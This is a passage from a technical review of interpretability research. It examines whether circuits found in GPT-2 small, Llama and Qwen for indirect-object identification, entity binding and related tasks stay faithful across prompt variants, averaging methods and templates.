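| 8.10 | S-inhibition | Favours the repeated John | About the same |

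The last two rows suggest why GPT-2 small still does fairly well on DoubleIO. Three of its four S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the correct duplicate even when both names are repeated. Other heads show little sign of the effect. In both the model and the circuit, duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend about equally to the two names, and induction head 5.8 attends more to the repeated Mary.

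S2 Hacking is a clear case of a circuit overfitting its templates. Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by token position as well as by head, and the label S2 comes from the researcher, who knows which name is the wrong answer. This knowledge is harmless on the original prompts, because S2 is also the only repeated name and the network can detect the repetition. DoubleIO prompts repeat two names, so keeping only the path from S2 in effect supplies the information about which one to suppress. The circuit's definition had come to depend on the fact that all 15 templates repeat only the subject, so testing more names in the same templates could not have exposed the problem.

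### Do the heads generalise, or the circuit?

Nainani and colleagues next looked for circuits that do match the model on the variants. They started from the original circuit and restored paths from one input token at a time. For DoubleIO, restoring the paths from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model. This added ten edges, two for each of the three duplicate-token heads and the two previous-token heads. Restoring paths from the first "Mary" made little difference, and restoring them from other tokens made the match worse. For TripleIO, the best circuit added the same ten edges and ten more for the third "Mary".

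| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Heads shared with the original circuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edges shared with the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 0.765 | 0.79 |

(The original table gives 0.778 for the last figure, but 0.974 divided by 1.227 is 0.79, which is also the value in the paper's text.)

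The edge overlaps are weaker evidence of reuse than they look, because a search that starts with all 110 old edges and adds ten must end with an overlap of 110/120, or 92%, whatever the model does. Path patching, which replaces a head's contribution along one path and measures the effect on the output, gives better evidence. The researchers applied it to every head, much as Wang and colleagues had done on the original prompts. The same name-mover heads had the largest direct effects on the answer, and no new head had an effect large enough to be added to the group. The same S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers. Paths from the second "Mary" had a strong effect, opposite in direction to that of paths from the second "John", as one would expect if the "Mary" paths led the model to suppress the correct name.

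The heads' attention patterns also changed little within the original circuit. For most heads, attention to the relevant token changed by no more than about 0.05 between the original prompts and the variants. Head 8.6 was the main exception. In the full model, attention changed more for several heads, particularly the name movers.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". That is a fair description of the heads, since GPT-2 small appears to use the same 26 when the prompt repeats the name Mary. If it had used a different set, the result would have been much worse for the IOI study.

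The conclusion is hard to accept for the published circuit, a particular set of heads and paths meant to explain the model's output. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's. Someone using the circuit to predict how GPT-2 small responds to repeated names would expect almost no effect, but the model's logit difference actually drops a lot. Nainani and colleagues themselves say that the circuit's performance on the variants is not faithful to the model. Their extended circuits reproduce the drop, but these are new circuits that the researchers found with the help of the new prompts.

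The prompts are also a fairly gentle test of generalisation, because they insert sentences into the original templates and keep the two people side by side at the start. Rai and colleagues tested automatically discovered circuits on passive sentences and three-person prompts, which depart further from those templates.

### Name order and averaging

Half of Wang and colleagues' prompts are in ABBA order and half in BABA, and the published faithfulness of 87% pools the two. Miller and colleagues separated them and found consistently higher faithfulness on BABA prompts, where the indirect object is the second name mentioned. The circuit therefore fits unevenly even on the prompts used to discover it, possibly because the model processes the two orders through partly different circuits, as Wu and colleagues found for templates more generally.

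Name order also matters on DoubleIO, where Nainani and colleagues found that both the model and the extended circuit had a larger logit difference when the indirect object came first. They traced this to head 2.2, a previous-token head that puts most of its attention on whichever name appears first. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which concerns how well the circuit matches the model rather than how well each of them does the task.

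The score also depends on the order in which a researcher averages and divides. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. The alternative is to take the ratio on each prompt and then average the ratios:

- Ratio of averages: mean(circuit's logit difference) / mean(model's logit difference)
- Average of ratios: mean(circuit's logit difference / model's logit difference)

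Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave the same circuit substantially higher scores. An invented example with three prompts shows how this can happen.

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Ratio | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.00 | 0.5 |

The ratio of averages is 0.88, close to the published figure for IOI, while the average of the ratios is 2.55. Almost all of the difference comes from prompt 3, even though the circuit's output is closest to the model's on that prompt.

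Both methods can mislead. The ratio of averages gives the most weight to prompts where the model has a strong preference, and it lets an overshoot on one prompt cancel a shortfall on another. The average of ratios weights every prompt equally, but a few prompts where the model is nearly undecided can dominate the result. Miller and colleagues found that even the middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average, and recommend that researchers also report the worst case.

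Faithfulness also depended on the prompts used for ablation, rising steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template, so their 87% faithfulness partly reflects that choice.

### The worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the worst case by searching ordinary task prompts for the ones on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The IOI prompts varied only mildly, with different names, places and objects in a fixed sentence structure. There were only eight objects: a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack.

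They measured the difference with KL divergence, which compares the two output distributions over the whole vocabulary and is zero when they are identical. This is a stricter test than the logit difference, because a circuit that ranks Mary above John but makes "them" the most likely next word can have a perfect logit difference and a poor KL divergence. For a rough sense of scale, if the model were certain of one name, a divergence of 0.6 would mean the circuit gave that name a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 5 would mean less than 1%.

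In the original IOI dataset, each prompt and its corrupted partner share a place and object and differ only in the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a million of these matched pairs and a million free pairs, in which the corrupted prompt could have a different place and object.

| KL divergence | Matched pairs | Free pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 5.15 |
| Median | 0.42 | 5.12 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 9.25 |
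| Maximum | 8.83 | 14.64 |

The mean is almost nine times as high with free pairs. Under the three-step rule, the place and object shouldn't matter, and Wang and colleagues don't describe any head as tracking them, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso regard free pairing as a fair test. But the original study claimed only that the circuit identifies the right name, which it can do without reproducing the probability of every other word. With free pairs, the circuit's top answer was often "them", which is little evidence of how it chooses between two names.

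The more telling failures are in the matched pairs. In all ten of the worst cases the paper lists, the model answers correctly and the circuit names the giver as the recipient. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to somebody. The model answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob", with a logit more than six points above its next choice. On DoubleIO, by contrast, the circuit did better than the model.

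Two romantic objects, kisses and necklaces, account for seven of these ten failures, although there are eight possible objects. A breakdown of the free pairs by object showed the same tendency in the highest percentiles. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. They did not identify these parts, and basketballs also appear among the worst cases for both kinds of pairing.

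The corrupted prompts may also explain some of the failures. In four of the ten worst matched pairs, the corrupted prompt contains one of the two names in the original. For instance, the corrupted prompt for Stephen and Jacob is about Jacob and Kelly. Such overlap should be rare when names come from a long list, and it could make the replacement activations carry misleading information about a name that matters. A separate problem is that in two of the ten entries listed for free pairs, the circuit's top answer is the correct name, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13.

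Not every circuit fails this severely. For the greater-than task, the same test with matched pairs gave a mean divergence of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.60, and even in the ten worst cases the circuit's top answer was a valid year. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a test for bad cases can bound the 99th percentile with 95% probability using 1,049 independent samples, if the researcher takes the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound. The guarantee applies only to the distribution sampled, so a bound for one template does not apply to another.

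### Small denominators

Wu and colleagues offer a reassuring explanation for the extreme scores on individual prompts. Faithfulness on a single prompt is the circuit's response to the change from the corrupted prompt to the normal one, divided by the full model's response to the same change. When the model's response is close to zero, a small absolute error becomes a huge relative one. If the model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000%.

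Faithfulness scores varied widely even when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, using their own refinement of EAP-IG. This suggests that the variation does not come only from averaging edge scores across prompts, which produces a circuit that suits some prompts better than others. Their main example is a set of subject-verb agreement prompts, for which they measured unfaithfulness, the distance of faithfulness from 1. On one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges but rose to about 80 at a larger size, even though the circuit came from that prompt alone.

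They then compared the relative and absolute errors across prompts. Unfaithfulness, the relative error, tended to be highest where the model's response was weakest, while the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to grow with the size of the response. So on the prompts with the worst scores, the circuit's output was generally close to the model's. The same trends appeared for IOI and greater-than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, a model of similar size.

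Division is only part of their explanation. When the model responds strongly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much more than usual, while the many minor edges contribute only slightly more. The minor edges therefore make up a larger share of a weak response, and a circuit with a fixed number of edges captures a smaller fraction of it. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling and recommend making any overall measure of faithfulness more lenient for prompts with a weak response.

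This is a good answer to the outliers that Miller and colleagues reported and a reason to distrust the average of ratios. The analysis used automatically discovered circuits, so it is not direct evidence about Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the arithmetic is the same for any circuit.

Several of the other findings survive it:

- The gap between ABBA and BABA prompts appears under both ways of averaging, and the ratio of averages has no tiny denominators in it.
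- The median score above 100% under edge ablation can't be the work of a few outliers.
- On TripleIO the absolute gap between circuit and model is 1.947, more than five times the gap on the original prompts, so the high ratio there reflects a real divergence.
- KL divergence has no denominator of this kind, so the failures in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* need another explanation.

Wu and colleagues describe the variation between individual prompts as largely benign, but they regard the variation between templates as a serious obstacle to finding one circuit for a whole task.

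### Prompts the model gets wrong

A small denominator often means that the model scores the two names almost equally, and it gets some of these prompts wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. They generated IOI prompts from 15 templates in both name orders, sorted them by whether GPT-2 small ranked the correct name first, and checked how often the circuit chose the same name as the model.

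Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit answered correctly on about 85% of the model's errors. Its normalised faithfulness was still 0.956, because GPT-2 small makes so few errors on this task that they hardly affect the average. The same pattern appears on DoubleIO and TripleIO, but here the prompts are of the original kind. When activations from single ABC prompts replaced the means, agreement rose to 40.6% on the model's errors but fell to 91.2% on its correct answers.

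Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors only because they are close calls, in which a slight difference between circuit and model could flip the answer. They compared the errors with correct answers that the model had given by equally narrow margins. In every IOI setting they reported, the circuit still agreed with the model less often on the errors, so close calls alone don't explain the result. The small-denominator argument is therefore less reassuring, because a small absolute gap can still change the answer, and the circuit's departures from the model tend towards the correct one.

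Many of the errors seem to come from parts of the model outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues saw an early sign of missing parts when they disabled the same heads in the circuit and the full model. The two logit differences then differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference. Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would bring the errors back, and restored 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts, which included 225 errors, this raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Adding the same number of random combinations recovered fewer errors, as did adding a simple bias towards the subject's name.

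## How often does a circuit found on one form of a task stay faithful on another?

The IOI circuit's trouble with new prompts could be specific to that circuit. Rai and colleagues tested transfer more widely, on 136 pairs of dataset variants that share an underlying task but differ in wording, order, length or complexity. The researchers found a separate circuit for each variant and counted it as transferring if it was about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded. Circuits therefore generalised in 32% of pairs if transfer must work both ways, and in 95% if one direction is enough.

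### Early checks on the greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already tried a small version of this test in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They found their circuit on a single template about an event lasting from one year to another, with 120 nouns for the event. In this circuit, attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and the last four MLP blocks raise the probability of later years. On the original template, the circuit kept 89.5% of the model's performance, measured as the probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones.

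They then ran the same circuit on other prompts that call for a larger number. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance when the event "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% when the price of a luxury good ranged from one figure to another. On a rising list of years, it recovered only 67.8%. For that task, GPT-2 small used the whole circuit plus one more MLP block and two more heads, and adding these to the circuit raised the figure to 90.3%.

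GPT-2 small also used the circuit on some prompts that it answers incorrectly. When a prompt gives the year an event ended and asks when it started, the model still predicts a later year through the same components. The circuit explains the model well on these prompts because it reproduces the mistake. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for two digits, the circuit could have solved the prompt, but the model always repeated YY and relied on other components.

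The paper calls these checks "primarily qualitative". Apart from the extended circuit for the list, it gives no score for a circuit fitted to the new prompts, so it is hard to tell whether 88.9% is close to the best achievable. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues later found separate circuits for the price prompts and the list prompts. The greater-than circuits were highly faithful on one another's prompts, although they shared only about 40% of their combined edges.

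### Four tasks in 32 variants

Rai and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the prompt's complexity, syntax, or domain (the kind of word that fills the slots). Each variant had 600 prompts for discovering circuits and 200 for testing them. Seven variants were forms of IOI.

| IOI variant | Prompt |
|---|---|
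| Two-person | The usual prompt, with both name orders pooled |
| ABBA | Indirect object named first |
| BABA | Indirect object named second |
| Passive | Ends "John was given a drink by" |
| Three-person | Mary, John and Sam go to the store, and two of them give a drink to the third |
| Filler | Adds that Mary was talking on the phone before John gives the drink |
| Letters | "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names |

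The filler sentence repeats the indirect object's name, much as DoubleIO does. In Rai and colleagues' example of the passive variant, Mary gives the drink, whereas she receives it in the active sentence, even though they describe the variant as keeping the giver and the recipient the same. "Mary" is still the name that occurs only once, so the three-step rule still applies.

Entity binding has 17 variants. Seven vary the length of the list of objects and boxes, from two objects to eight. Eight keep the list at eight objects and vary the position of the object being asked about. The last two replace commas with periods and box letters with colours. Arithmetic has five variants: sums of two or three numbers in symbols, and three ways of asking for a sum in words. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeating list of names, and the three variants change how far back in the list the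 right continuation appears.

Rai and colleagues compared two variants only when they differed along a single axis, so they could attribute a failure to one change. They also left out tasks that a model did badly, which excluded entity binding and arithmetic for GPT-2 small and arithmetic for Qwen2.5. Of the 136 remaining pairs, 101 come from entity binding, 21 from IOI, nine from sequence completion and five from arithmetic.

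### The transfer test

The test has five steps:

1. Run EAP-IG on the discovery prompts of each variant i and keep the top 5% of edges as circuit C_i. That is about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small and roughly 50,000 in Llama-3.1-8B.
2. Measure the normalised faithfulness of C_i on the test prompts D_j of each variant j. The scores f(C_i, D_j) form a grid, with each circuit's score on its own variant along the diagonal.
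3. Compute how far the visiting circuit falls short of the home circuit on the same test prompts.
4. Estimate how much a faithfulness score moves by chance.
5. Count a failure only if the shortfall exceeds that chance variation.

The shortfall in step 3 is easy to confuse with the drop a circuit suffers when it leaves its own dataset:

- shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)
- drop(i → j) = f(C_i, D_i) − f(C_i, D_j)

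The shortfall compares two circuits on the same prompts, whereas the drop compares one circuit's scores on two sets of prompts. The shortfall is fairer when the variants differ in difficulty, because both of its scores use the same prompts and the same denominator. But it depends on the quality of the home circuit. If EAP-IG finds a poor circuit for variant j, almost any circuit found on another variant can match it.

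To estimate the chance variation in step 4, Rai and colleagues drew two bootstrap samples of a variant's test prompts, scored its home circuit on each, and took the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056, with a range from 0.013 to 0.219. They excluded one further pair, whose floor was about 1.22 because the full model and the empty circuit had almost the same score.

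Replacing names with letters in GPT-2 small gives this part of the grid:

| Circuit found on | Tested on names (two-person) | Tested on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Names (two-person) | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The names circuit has a shortfall of 0.83 − 0.56 = 0.27 on letters, and the letters circuit has a shortfall of 0.73 − 0.60 = 0.13 on names. Both shortfalls exceed the noise floor of 0.04 for this pair, so neither circuit transfers. The names circuit has the larger shortfall, but the letters circuit has the larger drop (0.23, compared with 0.17).

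With the two name orders in GPT-2 small, the measures lead to opposite verdicts:

| Circuit found on | Tested on ABBA | Tested on BABA |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The BABA circuit's score drops by 0.30 on ABBA prompts, but it counts as transferring because the ABBA circuit scores only 0.59 on them. The ABBA circuit's score drops by only 0.07 on BABA prompts, but it counts as failing to transfer because the BABA circuit scores much higher on them.

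The noise floor also doesn't account for how much the circuit itself would change with a new discovery set or a better search, because it resamples only the test prompts. That variation can be large. On two-person prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuit found on those same prompts scored 0.73, while the circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.85. This gap of 0.12 is three times the 0.04 floor from the comparison of names with letters.

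### Results by task

| Task | Both transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Almost three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding in two models, so the totals mostly describe that task. Among the remaining pairs, 15 transfer both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way. Many pairs also share a circuit, since the eight position variants produce 28 pairs per model from eight circuits. One weak circuit can therefore turn several pairs into one-way transfers.

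IOI has a higher failure rate than the overall rate, with 22 failures in 42 single transfers. In GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers have studied IOI most, no IOI pair transfers both ways. Sequence completion has no failures in any of the three models.

Even a very small shortfall can count as a failure here. The arithmetic circuits all score at least 0.90 on every variant tested, and no shortfall exceeds 0.03. Two arithmetic pairs still count as one-way because the noise floors for arithmetic are between 0.013 and 0.031. Entity binding has noise floors of up to 0.219, so a much larger shortfall can pass. The test shows only whether a difference is larger than sampling noise in the test set, so a researcher who wants to know whether a circuit is still usable has to look at the scores.

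### Pairs that fail both ways

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for different forms of a task. The table gives the shortfall in each direction.

| Model | Variants | First circuit on second variant | Second circuit on first variant | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names, letters | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
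| Llama-3.1-8B | Names, letters | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Names, letters | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three-person, filler | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Positions 1 and 8 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Positions 3 and 8 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Positions 4 and 8 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Replacing names with letters barely alters the sentence, but it is the only change for which circuits fail in both directions in all three models. The passive variant alters the sentence more but never fails in both directions in this test. The letter result also held when Rai and colleagues repeated the IOI comparison in GPT-2 small with a different discovery method, which ablates each edge directly instead of using gradients. The shortfalls between names and letters were 0.28 and 0.29.

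The circuits in the table fail in both directions, but in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5 a single circuit of the same size can be fairly faithful on both names and letters. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on BABA prompts scores 0.85 on two-person names and 0.77 on letters, compared with 0.73 and 0.83 for the two home circuits. In Qwen2.5, the three-person circuit scores 0.95 on names and 0.80 on letters, compared with 0.93 and 0.84 for the home circuits. Both of these circuits come from prompts that contain no letter labels.

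Some of the other failures are mild. The position 8 circuit in Qwen2.5 scores 0.96 on position 3 prompts and fails only because the circuit found on those prompts scores 1.08, which is further from a perfect match of 1. The position 8 circuit also scores 0.92 on position 4 prompts, and Llama's three-person circuit scores 0.91 on filler prompts. Most researchers would accept any of these circuits as faithful.

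The median Jaccard overlap in edges was lowest, at 0.45, for pairs of circuits that did not transfer in either direction. It was nearly the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and pairs that transferred both ways (0.54). Even circuits found on two halves of the same variant's data had an overlap of only 0.58. In arithmetic, the circuits for two and three numbers had an overlap of 0.36 but scored identically on both variants.

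### The position of the queried object

The largest shortfalls come from entity binding. In Rai and colleagues' full grid, the Qwen2.5 circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scores 0.80 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, a drop of 0.53. It therefore explains little of what the model does on the eighth-object questions. The circuit found on those questions scores 0.93 on them, so the first-object circuit falls short of it by 0.66. Rai and colleagues highlight this case but describe the first-object circuit as falling from 0.93 on its own prompts to 0.27, although 0.93 is the eighth-object circuit's score.

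| Position of the queried object | Position 1 circuit | Position 8 circuit | Home circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The position 1 circuit's score falls only slightly over the first seven positions, then drops sharply at position 8. The circuits for positions 2 to 6 also score poorly there, between 0.29 and 0.63, and only the position 7 circuit, at 0.82, comes close to the position 8 circuit. The position 8 circuit itself scores at least 0.86 at every position. Whether a researcher concluded that the circuit generalises well would therefore have depended on whether they started with questions about the last object or the first.

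Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found independent evidence in *Mixing Mechanisms* that position matters to how models do this task. They studied entity binding in nine models, including the Llama and Qwen models used here, by swapping internal activations between pairs of prompts. The pairs were designed so that three possible mechanisms would give different answers. A positional mechanism retrieves whatever is at a given place in the list, a lexical mechanism looks up the item bound to the queried word, and a reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to the answer. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but became diffuse in the middle, where the other two mechanisms compensated for it.

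This makes it plausible that different positions need different edges, but it does not predict the pattern in the table. If the first and last positions both rely mainly on the positional mechanism, the position 1 circuit should do better at position 8 than in the middle, but it does much worse. Rai and colleagues' prompts also use shorter lists, of eight objects, so the model may have less trouble with the middle positions.

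### What a one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for the 86 one-way pairs. One variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two mechanisms may be distinct but share some parts. The first explanation seems to fit IOI with two and three people, because the transfer goes in the same direction in every model.

| Model | Two-person circuit on three-person prompts | Home circuit | Three-person circuit on two-person prompts | Home circuit |
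|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

A circuit that can track three people should be able to track two, so the three-person circuit plausibly contains the two-person one. The Llama figures fit this reading well, but the GPT-2 small results are less clear. GPT-2 small's BABA circuit, found on two-person prompts, scores 0.68 on three-person prompts, better than the three-person circuit's 0.56. The two-person circuit may therefore lack parts that EAP-IG missed, rather than parts that only three-person prompts require.

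Circuit size can also make transfer one-way. Hanna and colleagues compared two seemingly unrelated tasks in GPT-2 small, naming the category a thing belongs to ("diamonds, and other") and naming a capital's country. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. They attributed the difference to the category circuit being much larger than the other circuits, which made it more likely to include edges needed for other tasks.

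Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same budget of 5% of edges, but some circuits may use more of that budget on edges that contribute nothing. EAP-IG ranks edges one by one, so it may keep an edge from a component that receives no input within the circuit, or an edge to a component that passes nothing on. When Hanna and colleagues removed such edges from 1,000-edge circuits for subject-verb agreement, 916 edges remained with EAP-IG and 807 with EAP. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites the same problem as its reason for using ACDC. If one variant's circuit has more contributing edges than another's, it may transfer better for that reason alone.

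A circuit that overshoots the full model also counts as transferring, because the test counts only shortfalls. In Qwen2.5, the circuits found on lists of five to eight objects score between 1.23 and 1.98 on lists of two. The circuit that scores 1.98 produces almost twice the full model's effect. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), a circuit's faithfulness across tasks is higher if it contains the parts that help on the new task, whether or not it also contains the parts that hinder. Qwen2.5 also gets only 68% of the two-object prompts right, so a small denominator may inflate these scores.

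So some of the 86 one-way pairs probably arise because one circuit contains the other, and others because the circuit found on the tested form is weak or the circuit from the other form overshoots. The counts alone can't separate these cases.

### Circuits that fail at home

Whether circuits transfer between two variants can depend on the discovery method. In GPT-2 small, circuits found with EAP-IG on the two-person and filler variants transfer in only one direction. Those found with direct edge ablation transfer in both, and all four scores lie between 0.92 and 0.95. Circuits for the ABBA and passive variants also transfer in only one direction with EAP-IG, but with direct edge ablation they transfer in neither, and each falls well short on the other variant's prompts, by 0.42 and 0.26.

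Plain EAP circuits are often unfaithful even on the data they were found on. At 5% of edges, 17 of their 59 faithfulness scores on that data were below 0.3, including four at or below zero. For IOI in GPT-2 small, six of the seven scores were below 0.3. EAP-IG circuits all scored above 0.3 on the data they were found on, with a median of 0.90. The count of 136 pairs uses only EAP-IG circuits.

Transfer has no clear meaning when circuits don't work on the form of the task they were found on. In GPT-2 small, the circuit EAP finds on three-person prompts (the home circuit) scores −0.85 on those prompts, which is worse than no circuit at all. The filler circuit scores −0.18 on the same prompts. Its shortfall relative to the home circuit is therefore −0.67, which counts as easy transfer under the formula, even though neither circuit explains how the model handles three people.

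## Does a model use different circuits for different templates?

Small models, at least, use different circuits for some templates. When a circuit found on one wording fails on another, either the discovery method chose the wrong edges or the model handles the two wordings differently. In the second case, the circuit may still be accurate for the template it was found on. In GPT-2 small, circuits traced on individual prompts cluster by template. In some larger models, rewording an instruction changes the circuit much less, although small changes to a prompt's labels can still affect it.

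### One circuit per prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, because averaging edge scores over a dataset hides differences between prompts. Its method, ACC++, needs a single forward pass and no corrupted prompts. It starts from the components that directly raise the score of the correct name, then finds, for each attention head, the earlier outputs that make the head attend where it does.

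A head's attention score between two tokens is a sum over channels:

score(d, s) = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d is the residual stream at the token the head attends from, and x_s is the one at the token it attends to. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from the head's weights. Each earlier component adds its output to x_d and x_s, so the score splits into one contribution for every combination of component and channel. ACC++ removes the largest contributions one at a time until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, which Franco and colleagues call signals, become the edges into that head. ACC++ then repeats the procedure on the heads that produced these signals.

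The dataset had 15 IOI wordings in both name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination. The wordings differ only slightly ("went to the store", "were working at the store"). Franco and colleagues kept the prompts that the model answered correctly. They measured the Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap) between every pair of circuits, then repeatedly merged the closest groups.

GPT-2 small's circuits formed two distinct groups by name order, ABBA and BABA, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording, with little sign of name order. In Gemma-2 2B, the ABBA and BABA circuits tended to separate, but several groups mixed both name orders and wordings. Sorting prompts by name order would therefore help in studying GPT-2 small but make little difference for Pythia-160M.

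Name order can matter more than language. Franco and colleagues traced 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through the multilingual model mGPT, and the circuits grouped first by name order, then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

The groups were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared edges together with their channels. They were less clear for edges alone, and least clear for only heads and MLP blocks. Prompts in different groups thus share many of the same heads and MLP blocks, but these exchange different signals.

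The differences that put two wordings in separate groups can also be small. Franco and colleagues compared a typical "were working at the store" circuit in Pythia with a typical "were commuting to the station" circuit. Most heads matched almost one to one. One difference was an extra step by head 4.5 in the second circuit, possibly because "commuting to" introduces a second "to" that the model has to distinguish from the one before the answer.

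### Why one head receives different signals

Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small acts as a name mover in both name orders, ABBA and BABA. But the signals it receives at the final "to" in the typical ABBA circuit point in a partly opposite direction to those in the typical BABA circuit (their cosine similarity is negative).

Franco and colleagues' BABA example is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair" at "Kelly". Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes the same feature at the final "to". Head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because both tokens carry this feature.

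In the ABBA example, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer is the first item of the pair, so the same marker would point to the wrong person. Head 9.9 relies instead on more general cues about parallel structure. Both circuits also mark the indirect object as a proper noun, which helps head 9.9 find it.

The labels are tentative. A language model wrote them after reading text snippets in which each signal was strong. The "second item" label seems reasonable, since the snippets for that signal include computer code in which y follows x or "arr2" follows "arr1". But only 63% of the sampled GPT-2 small signals had labels that passed a statistical test against random snippets, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

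Wang and colleagues' original account also predicts some of this reversal, because the position signal from the S-inhibition heads is what changes between ABBA and BABA. A single mechanism that sends "first" in one order and "second" in the other would give head 9.9 opposing signals, so comparing the signals would sort the prompts into two groups.

Head 3.2 in the BABA circuit receives nearly the same signals as head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit, so different heads seem to handle similar information in the two orders. This is better evidence for two routes through the network than for two algorithms. ACC++ explains only attention, so it does not trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, and its threshold is chosen by a rule of thumb.

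### Template groups in other tasks

Wu and colleagues found similar groups with a method much closer to EAP-IG, so the pattern does not depend on ACC++. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts from several templates and scored every edge on each prompt separately. They kept the highest-scoring edges for each prompt as its circuit, generally choosing a circuit size at which the average faithfulness error fell below 0.2. They then calculated the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits.

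The clearest result came from subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, tested on 15 sentence patterns in singular and plural versions. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Noise in single-prompt circuits can't easily explain this split, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

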